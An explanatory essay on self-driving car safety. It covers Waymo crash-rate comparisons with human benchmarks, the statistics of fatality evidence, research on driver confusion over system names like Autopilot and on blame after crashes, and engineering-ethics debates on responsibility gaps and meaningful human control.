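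The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison before it had passed peer review. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (60 to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes.

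### Building the human benchmark

Nobody records every crash that human drivers have, so researchers must estimate the human crash rate. Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, illustrates the size of this effect with a study of San Francisco. Early testing took place in areas with fewer crashes than the county average, but after the commercial launch the human crash rate in the areas served was more than 30% above that average.

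A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the cars involved in them. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts the crashes its own cars are in, so the fair comparison is with the rate per car for human drivers. Comparing it with the number of crashes per mile driven by all cars would make the robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

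Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which it estimates are 32% of injury crashes. This estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

The choice of area can have a larger effect. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27, based on police reports from the whole urban area with no adjustment for unreported crashes. Under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 to differences in geography and data. An outsider should therefore be cautious about the exact percentage for any one city. But Waymo's cars have an injury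 crash rate of 0.67 in San Francisco, about half the lower estimate for human drivers, even though Waymo's figure includes minor injuries that the police might never have heard about.

### Objections to the comparison

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Excluding freeways from the human figures only partly addresses this objection. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes, but only 8% of human drivers', happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less. Waymo may therefore do more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. Neither comparison shows how hard the driving was, because nobody has published the miles driven under each condition.

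Another objection is that an average human driver is a low standard. The human figures include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as many people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% less frequent than for the newest ones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

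Robotaxis also travel between passengers with nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human crashes in the share that cause injury. This doesn't mean that Waymo's advantage per mile shrinks by 42%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

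Remote assistants advise the cars, so the crash rate reflects the combined performance of the cars and the assistants. It is the right figure for a resident who wants to know how dangerous the service is, but an engineer can't use it to predict how the software would perform alone, or what would happen if each assistant had to look after more cars. Waymo says an outside audit found that its assistance programme follows industry best practice.

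Scanlon, Kusano and several of their co-authors work for Waymo, which is a fair concern. They warn that anyone with enough data can run many comparisons and publish only the flattering ones, and they recommend announcing the benchmarks in advance and letting outsiders check the results. Waymo publishes its data for download, and the IIHS study reached a similar conclusion by another method, but IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage and descriptions of its own crashes. The comparison also excludes crashes in which the robotaxi touched nothing, because police data exclude vehicles that made no contact. If a cyclist swerved to avoid a robotaxi and fell without touching it, her injury would not count.

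### Other fleets and the federal crash reports

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies other than Waymo do not publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. That includes Tesla, which runs driverless taxis in six cities. Tesla accounts for most federal crash reports about Level 2 systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile. Those reports are also a poor guide to the taxis because they concern cars with a supervising driver.

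*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that cars run by Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. These early figures cover only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but Waymo's good record still cannot be assumed to hold for driverless cars in general.

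The federal data come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA designed it mainly to find defects, and it doesn't require companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records, which described 977 incidents. They removed those that were not crashes, were not on public roads, happened under manual control or had no usable description, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of these to the police. Many of the rest were trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each party's speed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so a drop in reports after that date would not show that the cars had improved.

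Jang describes other ways to misread the crash records. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and may mistake them for the whole industry's crashes. Towing is also a bad measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Jang attributes this to companies recovering any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

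To include companies that publish no mileage, Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into somebody else about an eighth as often as somebody else ran into them. For human drivers, the two figures are equal. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this kind of method suits driverless cars. Because the software does all the driving, they think it would be hard to find a type of crash that rises and falls with overall risk for both driverless and human-driven cars. Jang adds that a car that brakes abruptly could lead other drivers to hit it, which would make its own record of hitting others look better by comparison. Teoh and colleagues offer some reassurance about Waymo, whose cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles also ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, although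 this result could be due to chance.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet learns about them slowly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how slowly. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is approximately

e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is no worse than r, engineers need enough miles without a death that a fleet with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of such a record. Kalra and Paddock took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

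n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety by driving. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By June 2026, Waymo had logged about 200 times as many and was about a week of driving short of 275 million miles.

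That distance would be enough only if nobody had died. With one death, the same confidence requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but gives no separate rate for them, saying it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result.

The human rate in the formula is also open to dispute. Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths when they should have counted fatal crashes, some of which kill several people. This correction raises the required distance to 291 million miles. The distance falls if we instead count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the kinds of road where Waymo drives. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash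 would be enough. Waymo had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles they studied, but an average human fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

Showing that a fleet is *better* than people takes much longer if the difference is small. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement in the death rate. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 24 years.

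### What an average leaves out

A low crash rate is good evidence that the cars prevent injuries overall, but it doesn't show whether engineers could have foreseen a particular kind of harm. Suppose a fleet has 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,000, and five of the fleet's crashes happened because the cars ignored a police officer directing traffic. Preventing those five would raise the reduction only from 82% to 82.5%, even though any competent engineer knows that police officers sometimes direct traffic. Failures that cause no collision, such as passing the stopped school buses in Austin, don't affect the crash rate.

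An estimate based on only a few crashes can miss a problem or suggest one that isn't there. Teoh and colleagues' best estimate was that Waymo's cars had crashes with cyclists 19% more often than human drivers did. That was based on three crashes, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 62% less often to more than three times as often. Waymo's newer data contain nine crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 expected. In 2024, an engineer with only the earlier figures couldn't have told from them whether cyclists were safer around the cars, but she could still have tested how the cars behaved when a cyclist overtook them.

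### One update, thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping dead in the road on any given day. If the failures are unrelated, about four cars stop each day, and the city can cope. If they have a shared cause that occurs on one day in a thousand, the long-run average is still four a day, but all 4,000 cars stop at once. That fleet would have about a 69% chance of going a whole year without a stoppage, and engineers could learn very little about the danger from its perfect record. Such a mass failure has happened in Wuhan, where many of Apollo Go's cars stopped at once.

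Software updates also make a fleet's past record a weaker guide to its future safety. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that we can be sure all of a fleet's past miles are relevant only if nothing has changed. Waymo's totals combine every software version since the service began. The company defends this as normal practice in vehicle-safety research, because splitting the miles into smaller groups makes each result less certain. It judges each new version using its safety case and separate tests.

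Combining crash records from different software versions can hide a bad release. If an update doubled Waymo's injury rate for four weeks, the cars would have about 22 injury crashes instead of 11. Engineers who looked at those weeks alone would probably notice, but in the combined record, the reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%. A rise in serious-injury crashes would be even harder to notice. Waymo has had about one per 90 million miles, so even if an update tripled that rate, there would be only one every seven or eight weeks, and the company might have replaced the software before a second one happened.

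A shared program also lets a company correct thousands of cars within days, which no one can do with human drivers. Engineers need crash records for each version to tell from road data whether a correction worked. They also need to count events more common than crashes, such as hard braking or passing a stopped school bus, because few versions stay on the road long enough to produce a meaningful record of serious injuries.

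## Studies of people: what the word "autonomous" does, and who gets blamed

Most cars with driving automation still need a person to watch the road, so their engineers have to foresee what both the driver and the software will do. Researchers have studied whether names such as "Autopilot" make drivers less watchful, and whom people blame after a crash. These studies measure beliefs and behaviour, but they can't settle whether a car governs itself or who is responsible for a death, because most people could be wrong about either.

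### What drivers think a name promises

The best-known survey is Teoh's *What's in a name?* (2020). In 2018 interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers and asked each about two of five names for Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the drivers heard only the names, not which carmaker used them. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, and 6% thought they could safely nap, compared with 3% for the other names.

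About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Tesla's reputation is a more likely explanation, since many drivers would have recognised "Autopilot" without being told who made it. Taking one's hands off the wheel was also not equally wrong for all five systems, because Super Cruise checks where the driver is looking and, unlike the others, does not warn drivers who let go of the wheel.

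A newer British survey includes the name "Full Self-Driving". *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the answers of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, whom the polling company Ipsos questioned online in March 2025 for the Department for Transport. All five systems in the table need the driver's full attention.

| Name | No attention needed | Some attention needed | Full attention needed (correct) | Don't know |
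|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

Tesla's names drew the most wrong answers, 42 to 44%, compared with 26% for Ford's BlueCruise. Much of that difference comes from people who had no idea what BlueCruise was. Among those who gave an answer, the gap was much smaller, with 57% wrong about Full Self-Driving and 49% wrong about BlueCruise. Adding "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving left wrong answers at 44%, but it reduced the most dangerous one, that the driver need not pay any attention, from 12% to 4%.

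People who misread "Full Self-Driving" took the words in their usual sense. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus among regulators and developers, including Tesla, that a self-driving system is one whose user does not need to pay attention.

When Moss and colleagues asked about "an autonomous car", 31% said it needed the driver's full attention and 20% didn't know, the highest figure for any of the five general descriptions in the survey. Only 11% thought it needed no attention, compared with 23% for "a driverless car". SAE International had philosophical and technical reasons for advising against "autonomous", but this survey provides little evidence that the word by itself makes people overconfident. It could still do so in the name of a Level 2 system.

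People who had driven a car with driver assistance were more often wrong about Full Self-Driving (52%) than people who had not (38%). Among those who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 59% were wrong. Part of the difference may be that people who know little tend to choose "don't know" rather than guess. Most respondents did understand that drivers using these systems are not allowed to sleep, drink alcohol or hold a phone.

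### One car under two names

An experiment on a real road comes closer than a survey to showing whether a system's name changes how people drive. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) studied 90 drivers recruited around Washington, D.C., who had never used a Level 2 system. Half learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" in training that stressed its abilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" in training that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Everyone then drove the same car, a Cadillac with Super Cruise, for about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

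Both sets of training materials were accurate and stated that the system could not respond to a vehicle moving in from the side. Yet The Roanoke Star's *New research indicates marketing of driver assist technologies may be misleading* (2020) reports that 42% of the AutonoDrive group (roughly 19 of 45 people) believed the system would act to avoid such a collision, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group (roughly two people). The AutonoDrive group were also more likely to say that the system would make them comfortable using a handheld phone (45% compared with 13%) or eating (65% compared with 27%).

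The AutonoDrive group also spent more time with their hands off the wheel, though with Super Cruise this is not in itself misuse. More worryingly, they were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. At 60 mph, a car travels about 134 metres in five seconds.

*Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed account of the experiment, reports that most of the differences in expectations remained after the drive. Half an hour on a clear highway gives a driver few chances to discover what a system can't do.

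Because the name and the emphasis of the training changed together, this experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the name alone. A German study has the same limitation. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 employees of a federal road research institute videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw plain names such as "Assisted Mode", with short reminders of the driver's duties. The other saw advertising-style names such as "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders. The group with plain names and reminders correctly identified their own role 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group. The effect size, which is the difference in averages divided by the typical spread between people, was 1.32. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

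That probably overstates how much plain names would help in a showroom. Before the videos, everyone read an explanation of driving automation that used the terms "assisted", "automated" and "autonomous", so one group then saw names that matched what they had just read. Even in that group, only six of 19 people could rank the seven names by level of automation. The two groups' answers about which activities each system allowed, such as napping or watching a film, also did not differ significantly.

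### How trust grows with use

A system's name is only one influence on drivers. In an IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard, and most could not work out what was happening when the system failed to detect a vehicle ahead that was out of range. A short briefing did not fix this. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed and interviewed drivers using several systems and found that drivers made mistakes whatever the display looked like. They traced much of the misuse to what drivers already believed about the system.

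Drivers also learn to trust a system because it usually works. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one driver described a car that "swerved right out of the way" when somebody ran a red light. Another felt nervous when returning to manual driving. This trust has a reasonable basis, but one driver's experience is a small sample. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average. Somebody who drives 1,000 miles a month has about a 55% chance of seeing none in the first six months, and may have stopped watching for one by then.

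Not every study finds widespread confusion. Salehi et al. (2025) interviewed Autopilot users and found that most had initially understood the system fairly accurately, although some misunderstood its limits in city driving. Interviews like these can show how a misunderstanding arises but not how common it is among all drivers.

### Taking back control

A driver who has stopped watching the road needs time to take over again. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where people rode in an automated car until it warned them of a stopped vehicle ahead. Goodall (2014) reports in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* that people with seven seconds' warning swerved and braked excessively and failed to check their blind spots. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, cite the same study as evidence that drivers need seven seconds to take over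 safely. Both accounts could be right if seven seconds is enough to avoid the obstacle but not to do it well. At 100 km/h, a car covers 194 metres in seven seconds.

Other experiments in Banks and colleagues' review suggest that designers can't rely on a single takeover time. When drivers could take over at their own pace, they took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. After a handover, steering could take 35 to 40 seconds to become steady. A car designed around the average driver would therefore hand control to many people before they were ready.

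These times matter at Level 3, where the car warns the person before handing over. The problem is worse at Level 2, because the system can't warn the driver about a hazard it has missed, and drivers sometimes stop supervising. Before the fatal Autopilot crash in Williston in 2016, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. Nobody knows whether he would have held the wheel longer if the system had had a different name.

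### Sharing the blame for a crash

Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments on whom people blame when a person and a machine share the driving. Participants read about an imaginary crash that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on scales up to 100. For the machine, they rated either the car or the company that made it.

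In some stories the main driver was steering safely until the standby driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on whichever driver made the mistake, and whether that driver was human or machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. Participants blamed the human driver more in these stories.

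| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions, with ordinary and fully automated cars for comparison | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

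The difference went in the same direction every time, but its size varied. In the experiment that best represents the public, it was 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4. Awad and colleagues fear that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly when both driver and machine have failed, and they suggest that governments should set safety standards instead of leaving this to the courts. A difference of 2.6 points is weak support for so large a conclusion. The Key Largo jury held the driver mostly responsible, but it did not let Tesla off lightly.

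The second experiment is more informative about robotaxis. Participants gave the machine an average of 75.6 points when it was the only driver, 59.5 when a human was on standby and 48.5 when the human was the main driver. Some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. People who read about a fully automated car readily blamed the machine, though that doesn't show that their blame was fair.

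It is also unclear what participants meant by blaming the car. Awad and colleagues note that they may have wanted somebody at the company punished, which would explain why the car and the company received similar ratings. They may instead have blamed the car only as people blame a forest fire for destroying homes. Participants in the experiments were not asked what kind of mind, if any, they thought the car had, or asked about its engineers.

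Research on other machines suggests that describing a machine as autonomous shifts blame onto it. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan (2021) gave people stories in which a human and a robot worked together and something went wrong. Readers blamed a robot described as non-autonomous hardly more than the surroundings, but they blamed one described as autonomous almost as much as the human. This gives some support to Chiodo's suspicion that people pass blame to machines they regard as autonomous. But the human in these stories worked alongside the robot and had not built it, so the result doesn't show that readers would excuse a manufacturer.

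Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested more directly how people respond to a car that seems to have a humanlike mind. In their driving simulator, people trusted an automated car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. After a crash that another driver had plainly caused, they also blamed this car less than an otherwise similar one without those features. A company could therefore make its car seem more trustworthy without making it safer. The experiment did not test how people would judge the humanlike car if it had caused the crash.

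### How engineers see their own part

Engineers may also place responsibility elsewhere. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think it was their job, or within their power, to address the questions in ethical guidelines. Widder and Nafus connect this to the way such software is built from modules that pass between many people, so that each engineer sees only part of the product and little of its eventual use.

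The interviewees were not a sample of engineers who work on self-driving cars, a field in which safety standards require companies to analyse the whole vehicle. But driving software is often modular too, and some of its dangers come from how the modules interact. An engineer who improves the detection of pedestrians may never learn that another team's planning software brakes too late for the improvement to help. She can do her job well and still leave a foreseeable harm in place, unless the company has made somebody responsible for checking how the two programs work together.

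## What engineers owe the public

An engineer can do her own job well while her company sells a dangerous car. Writers on engineering ethics often use the Ford Pinto, a small, cheap American car of the 1970s, to discuss what she should do in that situation. The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could split it and start a fire. People burned to death in crashes they might otherwise have survived. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978, and in 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenage girls.

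### The Pinto and the duty to speak up

In *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations*, the philosopher Richard De George (1981) gave the Ford Pinto's engineers fairly modest duties. Their designs had to meet the safety standards of the time, and customers had a right to know how safe the car was. But he thought that engineers did not generally have to challenge their managers' decisions, since doing so could end their careers, and that correcting such problems was mainly the regulators' job.

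De George thought engineers *may* take a danger to the public if three conditions hold:

- The product threatens serious harm.
- They have told their superiors.
- They have then tried every other channel in the company, up to the board.

He thought they *must* do so only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm.

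Suppose an engineer at Uber in 2017 had noticed that the software didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and everyone up to the board had ignored her. De George would have allowed her to call a newspaper. Her test records might have convinced an outsider, but she could hardly have had strong evidence that a news story would make Uber change its software before a car hit somebody. On his view, she therefore had no duty to go public.

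Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, argue that engineers owe the public more than meeting safety standards, and point out that the Pinto met the standards of its time. Regulators also tend to act after people have died, and their rules lag behind new technology. The Pinto's danger lay in one component, whereas a self-driving car can cause harm through interactions between its software, its sensors and the people around it. Its designers are often the only people who can notice such a danger early.

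The complaint that standards for self-driving cars were slow to appear is weaker now than in 2017, because engineers can work to ISO 21448 and UL 4600. The lesson of the Pinto still holds, since a company can follow a standard and miss a danger that the standard's writers did not foresee. But De George was right that outsiders play an essential part. After Waymo's software update, a school district in Austin, not Waymo's engineers, kept reporting that the cars were passing stopped buses.

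Professional codes typically require engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, but Borenstein and colleagues find it unclear how to apply this requirement to a particular case. For example, a code doesn't specify how to weigh pedestrians' safety against the risk of false braking, since everyone affected is a member of the public.

### Five rules for people who make computing artifacts

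Borenstein and colleagues prefer a more specific set of principles, which Miller had drawn up with other computer scientists, engineers and ethicists. "The Rules", as they call them, apply to any computing artifact, meaning any product that includes a running computer program. In paraphrase:

1. People who design, develop or deploy an artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same and with those who knowingly use it.
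2. Sharing does not dilute responsibility. Each person answers for the effects that she could reasonably foresee, however many others took part.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
4. People can do any of this responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take account of the people, institutions and other technology around the artifact.
5. People who make, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the system around it.

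Rule 1 makes engineers responsible for foreseeable effects, even unintended ones. Tesla did not intend drivers to use Autopilot's steering on ordinary roads, but it could foresee that some would.

A harm is foreseeable if reasonable effort would have revealed it, so a company can't reduce its responsibility by skipping tests and foreseeing fewer harms. Borenstein and colleagues admit that people will continue to disagree about how much effort is reasonable, especially when a technology is new.

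When hundreds of people build a car, each may excuse herself because her share of the responsibility feels tiny. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Under Rule 2, an engineer who knew the brakes were too weak is fully answerable for keeping quiet, even if fifty colleagues knew too.

The rule works less well when knowledge is scattered across teams. If one team at Uber had known only that the software often changed an object's label, and another had known only that each change erased the object's history, neither could have foreseen the tracking failure in Tempe. Rule 2 on its own would excuse everyone. Rule 4 partly fixes this, because a reasonable effort to understand how a system works includes asking what the neighbouring team's program does. But someone has to organise this, and the people who can are mostly managers.

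Under Rule 3, a passenger is responsible only for what she knowingly does. A woman who takes a robotaxi to hospital cannot judge its software, so she bears little responsibility. A parent who sends a small child alone in a car whose instructions forbid it would bear more. Borenstein and colleagues ask how open companies will be about how the car would behave in a case like that.

Rule 5 forbids deceiving users, so a company would break it by giving a Level 2 system a name that suggests the system drives itself. But the rule doesn't protect pedestrians or regulators, who aren't users, so it wouldn't cover Cruise's false report to federal investigators. A better rule would forbid deceiving anyone who relies on the information to stay safe or to keep others safe.

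Borenstein and colleagues also want each company to show, before releasing its cars, that they will not make the roads more dangerous. Companies would do this in closely monitored trials on test tracks, which the paper compares to the trials required of drug companies. Track tests can reveal that a car fails to stop for a dummy, but they can't show how a fleet will affect road safety, which takes many millions of miles to measure. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because volunteers in a drug trial agree to the risk, whereas a car collecting those miles on public roads endangers people who haven't agreed to it. A company can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by starting on a few streets with attentive test drivers.

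### The responsibility gap

Rule 1 covers foreseeable effects. It leaves open who, if anyone, should answer for harm that even careful engineers did not foresee. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in some cases nobody should. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew enough about what might happen.
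2. A machine that learns may act on rules that no person wrote, so its makers and users can lack both control and knowledge.
3. The machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about military robots by ruling out each candidate for blame. If the programmers have warned that the robot might attack the wrong target, they have not been negligent, and holding them responsible for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sends the robot into battle doesn't control which target it picks. Punishing the robot makes no sense unless it can suffer.

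When a conventional car hits somebody, people usually hold the driver responsible, or the manufacturer if the brakes were badly installed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers what happens when an artificial agent causes harm and has no identifiable owner. This is a difficult problem for software that copies itself across the internet, but much less so for robotaxis, because a company chose their streets, holds their permits and can switch them off. Even if the staff abandoned the fleet while it was running, it would be fair to ask why they had not switched it off first.

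In practice, blame may fall on the wrong person rather than on nobody. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) warn in *What's my role?* that a human operator can become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for outputs she did not create and may not understand. They analyse the Tempe crash by separating four senses of responsibility: causing something, having a task, being open to moral judgement and being liable in law. Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber's managers had also failed in their task of supervising her.

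### Porter's answer to the gap

Porter accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge at the moment of harm, but denies that this leaves a gap. In one of her examples, a self-driving car takes a woman called Jacinta to the supermarket along a street where trees cast striped shadows. A child runs out from behind parked cars. The shadows delay the sensors for a few seconds, the car asks Jacinta to take over too late, and it injures the child.

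A drunk driver also lacks control when he crashes, yet we hold him responsible because he chose to drink and then to drive. Porter similarly traces responsibility back to the decision to let a machine do the driving, which she regards as delegation. When I send somebody to act in my place and with my authority, I have to answer for what follows as if I had done it myself. Jacinta took part in delegating the drive to the supermarket by starting the trip, regulators by approving the car for that kind of road, and engineers by determining how it would behave there. Porter thinks all of them must answer for the child's injury, whether or not they foresaw it.

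Having to answer is different from deserving blame. Porter holds that these people escape blame only if they took proper care, considered whether the risk was fair to those exposed to it, and had a purpose good enough to justify imposing it. Jacinta would fail the last requirement if she was only enjoying her new car, and Porter would blame her to some degree even though regulators had approved the car and she was using it correctly. She might escape blame if she had chosen it because it was safer or polluted less.

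This seems too hard on Jacinta. If the car is safer than she is, driving herself would have put the child at greater risk, and few people would blame her if she had an accident while driving carefully to buy milk. Porter replies that delegating to a machine imposes a special kind of risk, because the machine can cause harms that a human driver would not have caused and that nobody directly controls. That is a good reason for engineers to study such harms closely, but a weaker reason to blame the owner, since a child hit by a machine is no worse off than one hit by a person.

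Her argument works better for companies. She sorts unforeseen harms by how they come about. In an honest mistake, the engineers expected the behaviour but not the damage. In a genuine accident, something unexpected in the surroundings makes ordinary behaviour harmful. Sometimes the behaviour itself is unexpected, because of a hidden error or a new interaction between parts of the system. In each case, it is fair to ask the company what it did to look for the problem and why it thought the cars were worth the risk. If it has good answers, it may deserve no blame.

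Matthias might say that this concedes his point, because nobody would be to blame for some harms. But many ordinary accidents are also nobody's fault. A lorry driver, for example, may have a first, unpredictable heart attack at the wheel and kill somebody. A machine would be objectionable if it let negligent people escape blame or left injured people without help, and neither follows from Matthias's argument.

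### Paying for the harm and keeping control

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2015), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, concentrate on who should pay. They worry that heavy liability could discourage manufacturers from developing cars that would save lives. They also consider making the person on board responsible for watching the road and intervening, which would be fair only if she had a real chance to prevent the crash. Otherwise, blaming her for a death would be a kind of defamation. For cars in which nobody has to intervene, they prefer to make users bear the cost as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because every user imposes a similar small risk on others and it is mostly luck whose car hits somebody.

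The scheme would pay an injured child promptly without anyone having to prove fault. But if all users paid equally for a careless manufacturer's crashes, that manufacturer could have little reason to improve. An insurer can correct this by paying the victim and then recovering the money from the company at fault. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 works broadly this way.

Other philosophers try to prevent a gap from opening. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that a system should meet, neither of which requires anyone to hold the steering wheel. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They developed this condition from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsiveness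 to reasons. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for its effects.

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along the street failed at tracking, which requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in its situation. Cruise's reasons for making its cars pull over no longer applied with somebody underneath, but the car pulled over anyway. Tracing, which requires that someone understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for it, is a useful test for remote assistance. If a company gives a remote assistant two seconds to say whether a vehicle is a school bus, and she doesn't know that the car will drive past it if she says no, she doesn't really have control over the car.

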